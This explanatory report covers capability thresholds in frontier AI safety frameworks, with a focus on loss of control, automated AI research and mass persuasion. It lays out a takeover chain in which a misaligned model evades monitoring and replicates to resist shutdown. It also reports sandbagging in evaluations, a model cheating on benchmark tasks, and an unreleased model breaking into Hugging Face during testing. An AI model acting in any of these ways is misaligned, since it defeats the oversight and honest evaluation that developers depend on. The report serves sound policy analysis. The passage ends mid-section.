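# Setting thresholds for AI autonomy, AI research acceleration and other diffuse risks

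## What a capability threshold is and how it is used

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers specified safeguards, reviews or halts. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies describing which capabilities a company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The simplest thresholds are if-then rules. For example, if a model can give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, the developer must have protections against that use in place before release.

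METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

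The hardest thresholds to write concern loss of control, automated AI research and mass persuasion. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of improving AI, possibly so fast that new dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Mass persuasion is the use of AI to shift the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people in harmful ways. All three are diffuse risks, which means they could cause severe harm through many pathways, with no single actor, act or event to identify them. It is easiest to see how a threshold should work for biological weapons, because they involve a clear attacker, weapon and victims.

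### From threat model to safeguard

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the threat model for biology is roughly that people with a basic technical background but no specialist training get enough help from an AI model to make a known biological agent, so attacks by terrorist groups become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" only for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

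The company also requires a danger to meet several conditions before tracking it. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused with the tools available around 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company can still put a capability that does not meet these conditions on a secondary list for further research, but that list has no threshold levels.

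The next step is to turn the threat model into a capability level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defining the level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new biological agent, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved.

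The High threshold is based on uplift, which is how much more a person or team achieves with the AI than without it. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a demanding laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 40 of another 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a fourfold rise in the success rate. That figure depends on who the novices are and what the comparison group may use, and companies choose differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel weapons in which the user is a well-funded team, and it suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. A later baseline tends to reduce the measured uplift because the comparison group already has a capable chatbot.

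Developers run evaluations, which are tests or studies that measure what a model can do. Subject experts wrote OpenAI's biological evaluations, which cover five stages from the first idea for a weapon to its release and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The company runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. It then uses slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, to check whether the automated score reflects what the model can actually do.

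Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would score zero even if it knew all the answers. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A model may also perform worse in tests than in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. If this happens, OpenAI plans either to find a way around it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared contain commitments on elicitation.

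Google treats automated AI research differently from weapons risks. Outsiders might work harder than Google's own testers to get weapons help from a model, but Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore count its own progress at speeding up that research as evidence, alongside test scores.

Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, the results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

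A model above the High threshold for biology needs protections against misuse before outside release. It also needs security strong enough to guard its weights, the file of numbers a thief would have to copy to run the model. At the Critical threshold, a model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In practice, safeguards can include several measures that Anthropic uses against help with known biological weapons: automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, attempts by testers to break the filters, and rewards for outsiders who report ways around them.

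### Ruling out a crossing, and seeing one coming

Until recently, developers mostly used thresholds to show that a model had not reached them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. An argument that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out argument, and it usually rests on the model failing tests that a model at the threshold would pass. For example, a model that could coach a novice through difficult laboratory work would have to recognise common laboratory mistakes, so a model that cannot recognise them is below the threshold.

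The argument holds only if the testers properly elicited the skill they tested and that skill is necessary for the dangerous one. It no longer applies once a model passes the test, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because recognising mistakes is easier than coaching someone through the whole process.

OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before it had confirmed this, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and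 testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, concluded from further evaluations that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

When a rule-out argument fails, the developer has to argue for safety on other grounds. Anthropic describes this shift for sabotage by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. While the risk is only plausible, a developer can rely on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, the developer will probably need internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

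Safeguards take time to build, so a developer also needs advance notice. A leading indicator is a measurement that should change before a model reaches the threshold, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. In biology, scores on laboratory troubleshooting would be a leading indicator, and the number of attempted attacks would be a lagging one. OpenAI uses both terms for its top level of AI self-improvement, where the leading indicator is the skill of an AI research agent and the lagging indicator is a sustained speed-up in progress.

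Time horizon is another measurement that can give advance warning, particularly for work a model does alone. It is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take a professional four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours, however quickly the model works.

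Google sets alert thresholds below its main capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets a closer assessment. The alerts are meant to flag a model that might reach the main threshold before the next full round of tests. If progress speeds up and the margin looks too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also move the alert threshold after an alert if the closer assessment shows the model is still far from the main threshold and its risks remain acceptable.

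### Who sets the levels

Developers still choose their own thresholds, but lawmakers have begun to require that they have some. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The passage of the Californian law that METR reproduces requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

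The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the form thresholds must take. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company therefore has to define another. Under both texts, the developer chooses the level of each threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the two sets of rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

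The commitments attached to crossing a threshold have also changed. In its original policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced a substantial rewrite in February 2026. The current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also declines to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments for safety, and acknowledges that developers may have very different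 ideas of what makes a good argument.

### Too late or for nothing

A threshold can fail by triggering too late, after a model has gained a dangerous ability without protections in place, or by triggering expensive measures for a harmless model. OpenAI wants evaluations with both high recall (the share of real crossings that the tests catch) and high precision (the share of alarms that are real). Improving one usually worsens the other, because lowering the score that triggers an alarm catches more real crossings but also raises more false alarms.

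In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models, not Astra, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no monitoring was running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing, and it paused about two weeks of training. These measures are reasonable for containing a dangerous model but wasteful if the model is harmless. The company also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems under development.

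Anyone who writes a capability threshold has to answer five questions in order, because each answer narrows the next. The first is what harm the threshold represents, since without one nobody can judge whether the threshold is too high or too low. The second is what unit to use for measuring the distance to the threshold, such as uplift to a novice, a human job that the AI could take over, or a multiple of the normal pace of research. The third is what changes early enough in that unit to give warning. The fourth is what evidence counts for or against a crossing, and what happens when the tests neither show one nor rule it out. The fifth is who decides, which at OpenAI and Anthropic is, for now, mostly the company's own executives.

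## Why loss of control, automated research and mass persuasion resist a clear line

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons has an actor (a novice), an act (making a known agent), a harm (terrorist attacks) and something the actor lacks that the model supplies (expert help). Google's threshold has similar parts. It is reached when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

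The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States show why it matters what would-be attackers lack. Someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people and infected 17 others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, harvest, store and dry highly purified spores. Few people have those skills, so a model that taught them would enlarge the group of possible attackers. Testers can check whether a model teaches them.

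The causal chain for a biological attack is short:

1. A developer releases a model that can coach a novice through laboratory work.
2. A malicious novice uses it to make a known biological agent.
3. The novice releases the agent.
4. Large numbers of people fall ill and die.

Four conditions make it possible to draw a line here. The harm has one main pathway. It begins with a discrete event, the release of the agent. It depends mainly on what the model can do, not on how widely people use it, since one successful attacker is enough. Finally, testers can measure how well novices do without the model, which provides a baseline.

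The diffuse risks meet fewer of these conditions. Loss of control has two rows in the table below because its sudden and gradual forms differ so much.

| Risk | One main pathway | Discrete event | Depends on the model more than on how widely people use it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
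| Automated AI research | No | No | Partly | Yes, for pace but not for harm |
| Mass persuasion | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Gradual loss of control | No | No, or only at the end | No | Partly, mainly in the economy |

### Sudden loss of control

In the sudden form, one AI system escapes human control and does great damage. A typical chain looks like this:

1. A developer trains a very capable model with goals the developer did not intend, and tests do not reveal them.
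2. People give the model access to computers, money or other AI systems.
3. The model evades the monitoring meant to catch it.
4. It gains enough resources, or makes enough copies of itself, that nobody can shut it down.
5. It pursues its goals at people's expense.

Chin places a sudden AI takeover close to biological weapons, as a direct path to harm that a single agent follows. This form of loss of control is barely a diffuse risk. But the pathway is less clear than in biology. Chin notes that people who warn of a takeover seldom spell out the physical steps. They argue instead that a sufficiently capable system would seek power whatever its goals, so catastrophe is the default outcome. This leaves people writing thresholds without a particular step to test for.

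The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't, but here the AI is the actor, so there is no comparison group. Testers have to compare the model with the people and systems overseeing it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, a model in the top tier for loss of control is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. A developer could therefore move a model below that line by improving its monitoring, without changing the model. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

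Chin says protection against a sudden takeover has to come early, for example by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A threshold for loss of control can therefore depend on a threshold for automated research, which is also hard to set.

### Automated AI research

Faster AI research doesn't injure anyone directly. The harm comes later, and it may come from a different model:

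1. AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI.
2. New models arrive faster, with abilities that nobody has studied.
3. Safety testing, security and regulation fail to keep up.
4. Someone misuses a new model, or a misaligned one goes into use, before safeguards are ready.
5. Severe harm follows, perhaps through a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

This is why Google calls AI research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" rather than a harm. Google is concerned that this ability could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks, which would raise the danger from misuse, misaligned models and wider structural changes at the same time. High blood pressure is similar. It usually causes no symptoms, but it makes strokes, heart attacks and kidney disease more likely, so doctors set levels at which treatment should begin.

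Google likewise set its two research thresholds to guard against what a model could help to create. At the lower one, it worries that someone who stole the model could use it to build more powerful models with other dangerous capabilities. At the higher one, it worries that a thief with enough computing power might soon have capabilities well beyond those in any of its other thresholds.

The speed-up also depends on more than the model. Google expects it to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so the same model could transform research at one laboratory and make little difference at another with less computing power. Automated research does meet the condition of having a baseline, because a developer can compare its current pace with its past pace. OpenAI uses 2024 for this comparison, and Google refers to historical rates. But doubling the pace does not necessarily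 double the danger, which might hardly change if safety testing also became twice as fast.

### Mass persuasion

Persuasion can lead to harm in many ways, and most of them run through other people's decisions:

1. A developer releases a model that is good at changing people's minds.
2. A government, political campaign or fraudster uses it in a very large number of conversations.
3. Many people change their beliefs or behaviour, most of them only slightly.
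4. The small changes add up to something large, such as a different election result, a fall in vaccination or a run on a bank.
5. Severe harm follows from what institutions and the public do next.

Reach matters far more for mass persuasion than for weapons. Suppose 2 in every 100 conversations with a model change someone's mind. Then 1,000 conversations change 20 minds, and 50 million change a million. The model would score the same in a laboratory test either way, so a threshold based on that score would treat a harmless pilot project and a national campaign as equally dangerous.

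OpenAI similarly argues in its governance document that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. However, monitoring detects manipulation campaigns only after they have begun.

Mass persuasion may affect a discrete event such as an election, but the result has many causes, and nobody can rerun the election without the AI. Researchers can compare a model with a human persuader or a leaflet in individual conversations, but they have no such baseline for a whole society.

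### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted criteria for deciding which risks to track, and they overlap with the four conditions. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It is measurable only if tests closely track the potential for severe harm. An outcome is net new if it was not possible in 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of actor.

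OpenAI has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes them as established areas with mature evaluations. It also has a secondary list, whose entries it calls research categories.

Many of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control are in the research group. These include carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, surviving and replicating while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI previously combined some of these with self-improvement in a category called model autonomy. When it split the category, it tracked only self-improvement because the threat models for the other parts were not mature enough.

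Nuclear weapons are also in the research group, even though they have an obvious actor, event and harm. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A risk can therefore have a clear line in principle that a private company cannot test.

Self-improvement meets some of the criteria easily. The path to harm is plausible, and the AI systems of 2021 could not have automated AI research. The harm could be irremediable if people permanently lost control of a system. Severity is harder to judge because it depends on a later attack or failure.

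Measurability is the weakest point. Testers can measure how well a model does research, but the criterion requires a measurement that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences. OpenAI's research group of capabilities is also partly for those that cause no direct harm but could undermine existing safeguards. That fairly describes self-improvement, so the criteria could have supported placing it in either group.

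Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria less well overall. A path to severe harm is plausible, but a manipulated election is difficult to express in deaths or dollars, as OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. Influence campaigns existed long before 2021, though one person holding millions of tailored conversations at low cost would arguably be new. The hardest criterion to meet is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since beliefs usually change slowly and can change back. Google similarly cites the slower pace of harm, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons against very costly security. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria and deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

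Self-improvement is therefore the better fit, mainly because it is newer and may be harder to reverse. It is not clearly easier to measure, since in both cases testers can measure a skill without knowing how much severe harm it would cause.

### Gradual disempowerment

The hardest case for any capability threshold is one in which harm builds up without a dangerous model. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government with no sudden jump in AI ability and no AI system trying to seize power. Their starting point is that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour for over a century. If AI systems replaced most human work, that dependence would weaken:

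1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less power as workers and consumers.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies than from citizens' work, and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
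5. More automation weakens people's position further, until they can no longer command resources or influence important decisions.

The process reinforces itself, and attempts to stop it may only move the problem. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it just as it needs them less. Rising wealth could also hide what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people are richer than before but have less and less say in how the economy develops.

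Every AI system in this story might do exactly what its users ask. A developer could test each of its models for weapons skills, deception and persuasion, correctly find them all below its thresholds, and still contribute to the outcome. Chin adds that the danger here comes from general competence, which also makes AI useful, so there is little for a developer to restrict.

Chin cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small-scale precedent. One large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs. US share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. The shift to automated trading that made this possible had taken years. The danger came from how the programs interacted, so a test of any one of them could have missed it.

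Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society instead, for example through AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They acknowledge that many of the institutions they want to monitor lack an external reference point, and they do not say where the tipping points lie. Even if researchers found those points, a developer could not detect them by testing a model, so governments or statistical agencies would have to watch for them.

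The argument is theoretical and has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed most of their workers, the cycle might never start. Capability therefore does matter, because gradual disempowerment requires AI that can compete with people across most kinds of work. A threshold based on human jobs could show that such AI was getting close, but not how much influence people had already lost.

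### Thresholds as a prompt for precaution

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold need only mark the point at which a developer should become more careful, not measure harm. OpenAI calls its High level for self-improvement a "milestone" that suggests AI research may be starting to accelerate. The company says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will demand. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

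This is a strong reply, especially where harm may be irreversible and proof could come too late. But on this view the threshold does not show how dangerous the model is, so it gives little guidance on how much protection is enough. Doctors can decide when to treat high blood pressure because they have followed large numbers of patients and counted the strokes. Nobody has comparable records for automated AI research, so exactly where to put the line becomes a matter of judgement, which critics can call arbitrary.

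It can also be hard to know when to end the precautions. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tested the model's hacking skills directly and had an answer within 25 days. No comparable test can settle whether a model is persuasive enough to destabilise a country, so a developer may have to keep expensive safeguards indefinitely or remove them without resolving the original doubt.

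Even a threshold that triggered action at the right time might do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Developers respond to a crossed threshold with tighter security, misuse filters and closer monitoring, none of which would protect people's wages or give governments a reason to listen to their citizens.

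## Defining automated AI research by the job it replaces

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each define at least one level of automated AI research by naming people whose work an AI system could do. A company knows what its own researchers do, so it can ask how much of that work a model could take over. Under a job-based threshold, safeguards apply once the model could do enough of it.

The jobs are mainly those of research scientists, who choose problems and design experiments, and research engineers, who write and fix the software that runs the experiments.

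### The wordings

Anthropic's earlier threshold was the most modest. From October 2024 until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". "Remote-only" limits the job to what someone can do through a computer. Anthropic at first grouped this ability with dramatically speeding up AI progress, then made them separate levels in March 2025. If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to secure it against theft by non-state attackers and write a case explaining what the model might do if it were misaligned and how the company had reduced that risk.

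The current threshold, set in the July 2026 version of the policy, is much higher. It is crossed if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at costs within a factor of five. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. In principle the threshold also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now because it is easier to assess.

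OpenAI sets its High level at an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Half of its Critical level is also defined by a job, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other half is a test of how fast progress has become.

A model reaches Google's "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development) if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive costs. Google's test for faster progress is a separate level.

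| Threshold | Role | Share of the work | Cost limit | Human supervision | Baseline year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier line | One entry-level remote researcher | All | None | Unspecified | None |
| Anthropic, present line | All research scientists and engineers | All | Within a factor of five | None from research staff | None |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career research engineer assisting each researcher | Enough to match the assistant's impact | None | From the researcher | 2024 |
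| OpenAI, Critical (job-based half) | A research scientist | All, at a superhuman level | None | None, because OpenAI equates this level with full automation | None |
| Google, automation level 1 | Any team improving AI capabilities | All | Roughly comparable | None from the team | None |

A mid-career engineer is more skilled than an entry-level researcher, but OpenAI's High level may be easier to reach than Anthropic's earlier threshold because an assistant doesn't have to do the whole job. Google's "any team" could mean that automating a single team is enough, or that the model must be able to automate whichever team someone picks. The second reading fits better with Google's concern about what someone who stole the model could build with it.

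The safeguards reflect these differences. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only stronger security, while its High level for biology also requires protections against misuse before release. Google recommends security level 4, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for its automation threshold. Anthropic recommends roughly the same security for the whole industry at its current threshold, along with controls on insiders that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

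### Cost, supervision and the baseline year

Suppose a research engineer costs a company $1 million a year and a model that does the same work costs $3 million a year to run. The model would satisfy Anthropic's cost clause, which allows up to $5 million, but probably not Google's. If the running cost fell to $1 million, the model would satisfy both, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

A cost limit makes sense because a model that costs far more than the people it replaces is unlikely to replace many of them. But it is unclear what the cost should include. Research engineers use a lot of computing power for experiments, and this may cost more than their salaries. Google's term "all-inclusive" suggests that computing costs count, while Anthropic's definition leaves this open. OpenAI has no cost limit, although an assistant too expensive to give to every researcher would not have the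 impact its High level describes.

"Fully automate" also leaves unclear how much supervision a model may need. A junior researcher has a manager who sets tasks and checks results, so a model that needs the same amount of attention has arguably automated the junior's job. Anthropic's earlier wording did not settle this. Under its current threshold, any remaining supervision would have to come from people outside the research roles, such as executives. Under OpenAI's High level, a researcher would still be in charge.

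Only OpenAI's High level specifies a year for the comparison. The other job-based thresholds leave open whether a model has to do the job as it was when the company wrote the threshold or as it is when the model is tested. This ambiguity matters more as researchers hand more of their work to AI.

### A model that does 95% of an engineer's job

Suppose a model can do 95% of a research engineer's tasks, measured by the hours they would take a person, and a human does the rest. In a 40-hour week, the human part takes 2 hours. Someone also has to check the model's 38 hours' worth of work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, that adds 3.8 hours. A week of engineering then needs 5.8 hours of human time, so one engineer could do what used to take almost seven.

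This model probably meets OpenAI's High level, because it does most of an engineer's work under someone's direction, as a good assistant would. To qualify, it would have to match a strong mid-career engineer, and OpenAI would have to make it available to all its researchers. It would also have to make them more productive. A faster assistant might make little difference if they spent most of their time waiting for computing power.

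Whether the model meets Anthropic's earlier threshold depends on what is in the remaining 5%. If it consists of senior work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, the model may be able to do everything an entry-level researcher does. If it includes something every researcher has to do, such as noticing that a result is too good to be true, the model does not meet the threshold.

The model doesn't meet Google's automation level or the job-based half of Anthropic's current threshold, because both require full automation. It still wouldn't meet either if the share rose from 95% to 99%, even though one engineer could then do the work of about nine.

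It could still trigger the separate tests for faster progress. A sevenfold increase in engineering could speed up progress a lot, though not necessarily sevenfold, because research also needs ideas and computing power. The company might keep all its engineers and run many more experiments, so staff numbers are a poor guide to how much research a model has automated.

### Strengths and weaknesses of job anchors

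The main strength of a job-based threshold is that people can picture it. Managers hire, supervise and promote research engineers, so they have a fair idea of what a good one can do. Few people have a similar sense of what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean.

A job also consists of tasks, which testers can time and score. For its earlier threshold, Anthropic checked whether a model could complete, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It treated failure as enough to show that the model hadn't reached the threshold, because a model that can't finish a day's work can't do a job made up of months of such work. If a model succeeded, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly so by then.

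The first serious weakness is the gap between tasks and jobs. Besides completing tasks, a researcher has to decide which ones are worth doing, work with colleagues, and drop projects that aren't working. These parts of the job are hard to put into a test with a clear right answer, and they may be the last a model learns.

Jobs also change once people use AI. A spreadsheet can do much of the arithmetic that filled a bookkeeper's day in 1975, but it replaces little of a bookkeeper's job today, because bookkeepers already use spreadsheets. Similarly, a junior researcher who once wrote code may now spend the day instructing AI systems and checking their results. If the threshold is defined by the current job, it becomes harder to reach each time a model takes over another part of the work.

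OpenAI's 2024 baseline largely avoids this problem, but it will become harder to use. Researchers who joined later have no 2024 performance to compare with, and those who were there may misremember how long their work took. A developer that wants to use a fixed year as its baseline should record how its staff work in that year, including how long common tasks take.

Requiring full automation causes a different problem. As the 95% example shows, a few remaining tasks can keep a model below the threshold while research speeds up a great deal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a separate test for faster progress that a model can meet before full automation. This is a sensible precaution, because without it the full-automation threshold could trigger far too late.

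Full substitution is also hard to observe. Anthropic asks whether its models "would be able to" replace its research staff, and the only direct way to find out would be to have the models do the research without the staff. Without such a trial, the company has to infer the answer from tests and from how much of the work people still do.

### Why Anthropic dropped the entry-level line

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level line, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with a version that no longer used the entry-level line.

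The uncertainty mattered because, under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was under it. The threshold's wording made this difficult. A model may write code faster than any junior researcher and still be worse at learning, over several months, how a particular team works. It is unclear whether such a model has automated the job, and another coding test won't settle the question.

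The entry-level line had also become less useful. Because of the risk from biological weapons, Anthropic now plans to maintain the security that the line required. The company no longer needs the line to decide when to examine the risk of sabotage, because it covers sabotage in regular risk reports and has a separate threshold for misaligned systems. That threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, so a model could meet it without matching a junior employee.

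Critics can still object that Anthropic replaced a threshold it was struggling to show its models had not reached with one that is much harder to reach. A model could now do the work of every entry-level researcher at the company without meeting the job-based half of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. These would cover such a model, provided they did not depend on the same subjective judgement.

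### OpenAI's determinations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed all three models in its GPT-5.6 family, called Sol, Terra and Luna, below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, introduced a revised set of five tests. OpenAI had retired one older test because models were close to the maximum score, and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. The new tests cover different parts of a research engineer's work:

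- **Research debugging:** the model tries to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
- **KernelGen 1P:** the model writes fast, low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** the model tries to shorten the training of a small language model on one processor. The score is the share of training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38%.
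- **PostTrainBench Lite:** the model has five hours and one processor to improve an existing AI model.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** the model works on 72 machine learning competition problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its predecessor on several of these tests, but it often relied on a narrow set of strategies when improving other models. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is relevant to OpenAI's Critical level, because a model could be an excellent assistant without fully automating research. METR did not consider its time-horizon measurement for Sol reliable, because the model cheated unusually often on the tasks.

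GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs, but still below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small model, but OpenAI noted that this does not show an ability to design and run training at the largest scale.

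In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, did not reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from those included for information. It also has a section on threat modelling for self-improvement, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra card had covered threat models only for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks.

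The five tests introduced in July are narrower than OpenAI's definition of High. They measure how well a model completes set technical tasks, while the definition concerns how much more every researcher achieves than in 2024. An assistant who could fix 32 of 41 bugs that had held up experienced researchers would be very useful, so GPT-6 Astra may have met the definition despite missing the indicative score. But debugging is only part of an engineer's job, and OpenAI chose it partly because it expected early improvement there. Records of how much OpenAI's researchers get done with and without the model would be more direct evidence.

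The High rating probably made little immediate difference to how OpenAI had to protect GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the 2025 framework, the rating requires High-standard security, which the model already needed because OpenAI also rated it High for biological and chemical capabilities.

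## Defining AI research acceleration by a multiplier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a separate test for faster progress, which can catch a large acceleration that comes before full automation. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of such an acceleration in its February risk report, which argued that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR still accepted that conclusion, based on other evidence.

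A developer can express such a test as an acceleration multiplier, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by a baseline pace. At a multiplier of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

### The wordings

Anthropic's version of March 2025 used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with three times as much compute, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute grows ninefold.

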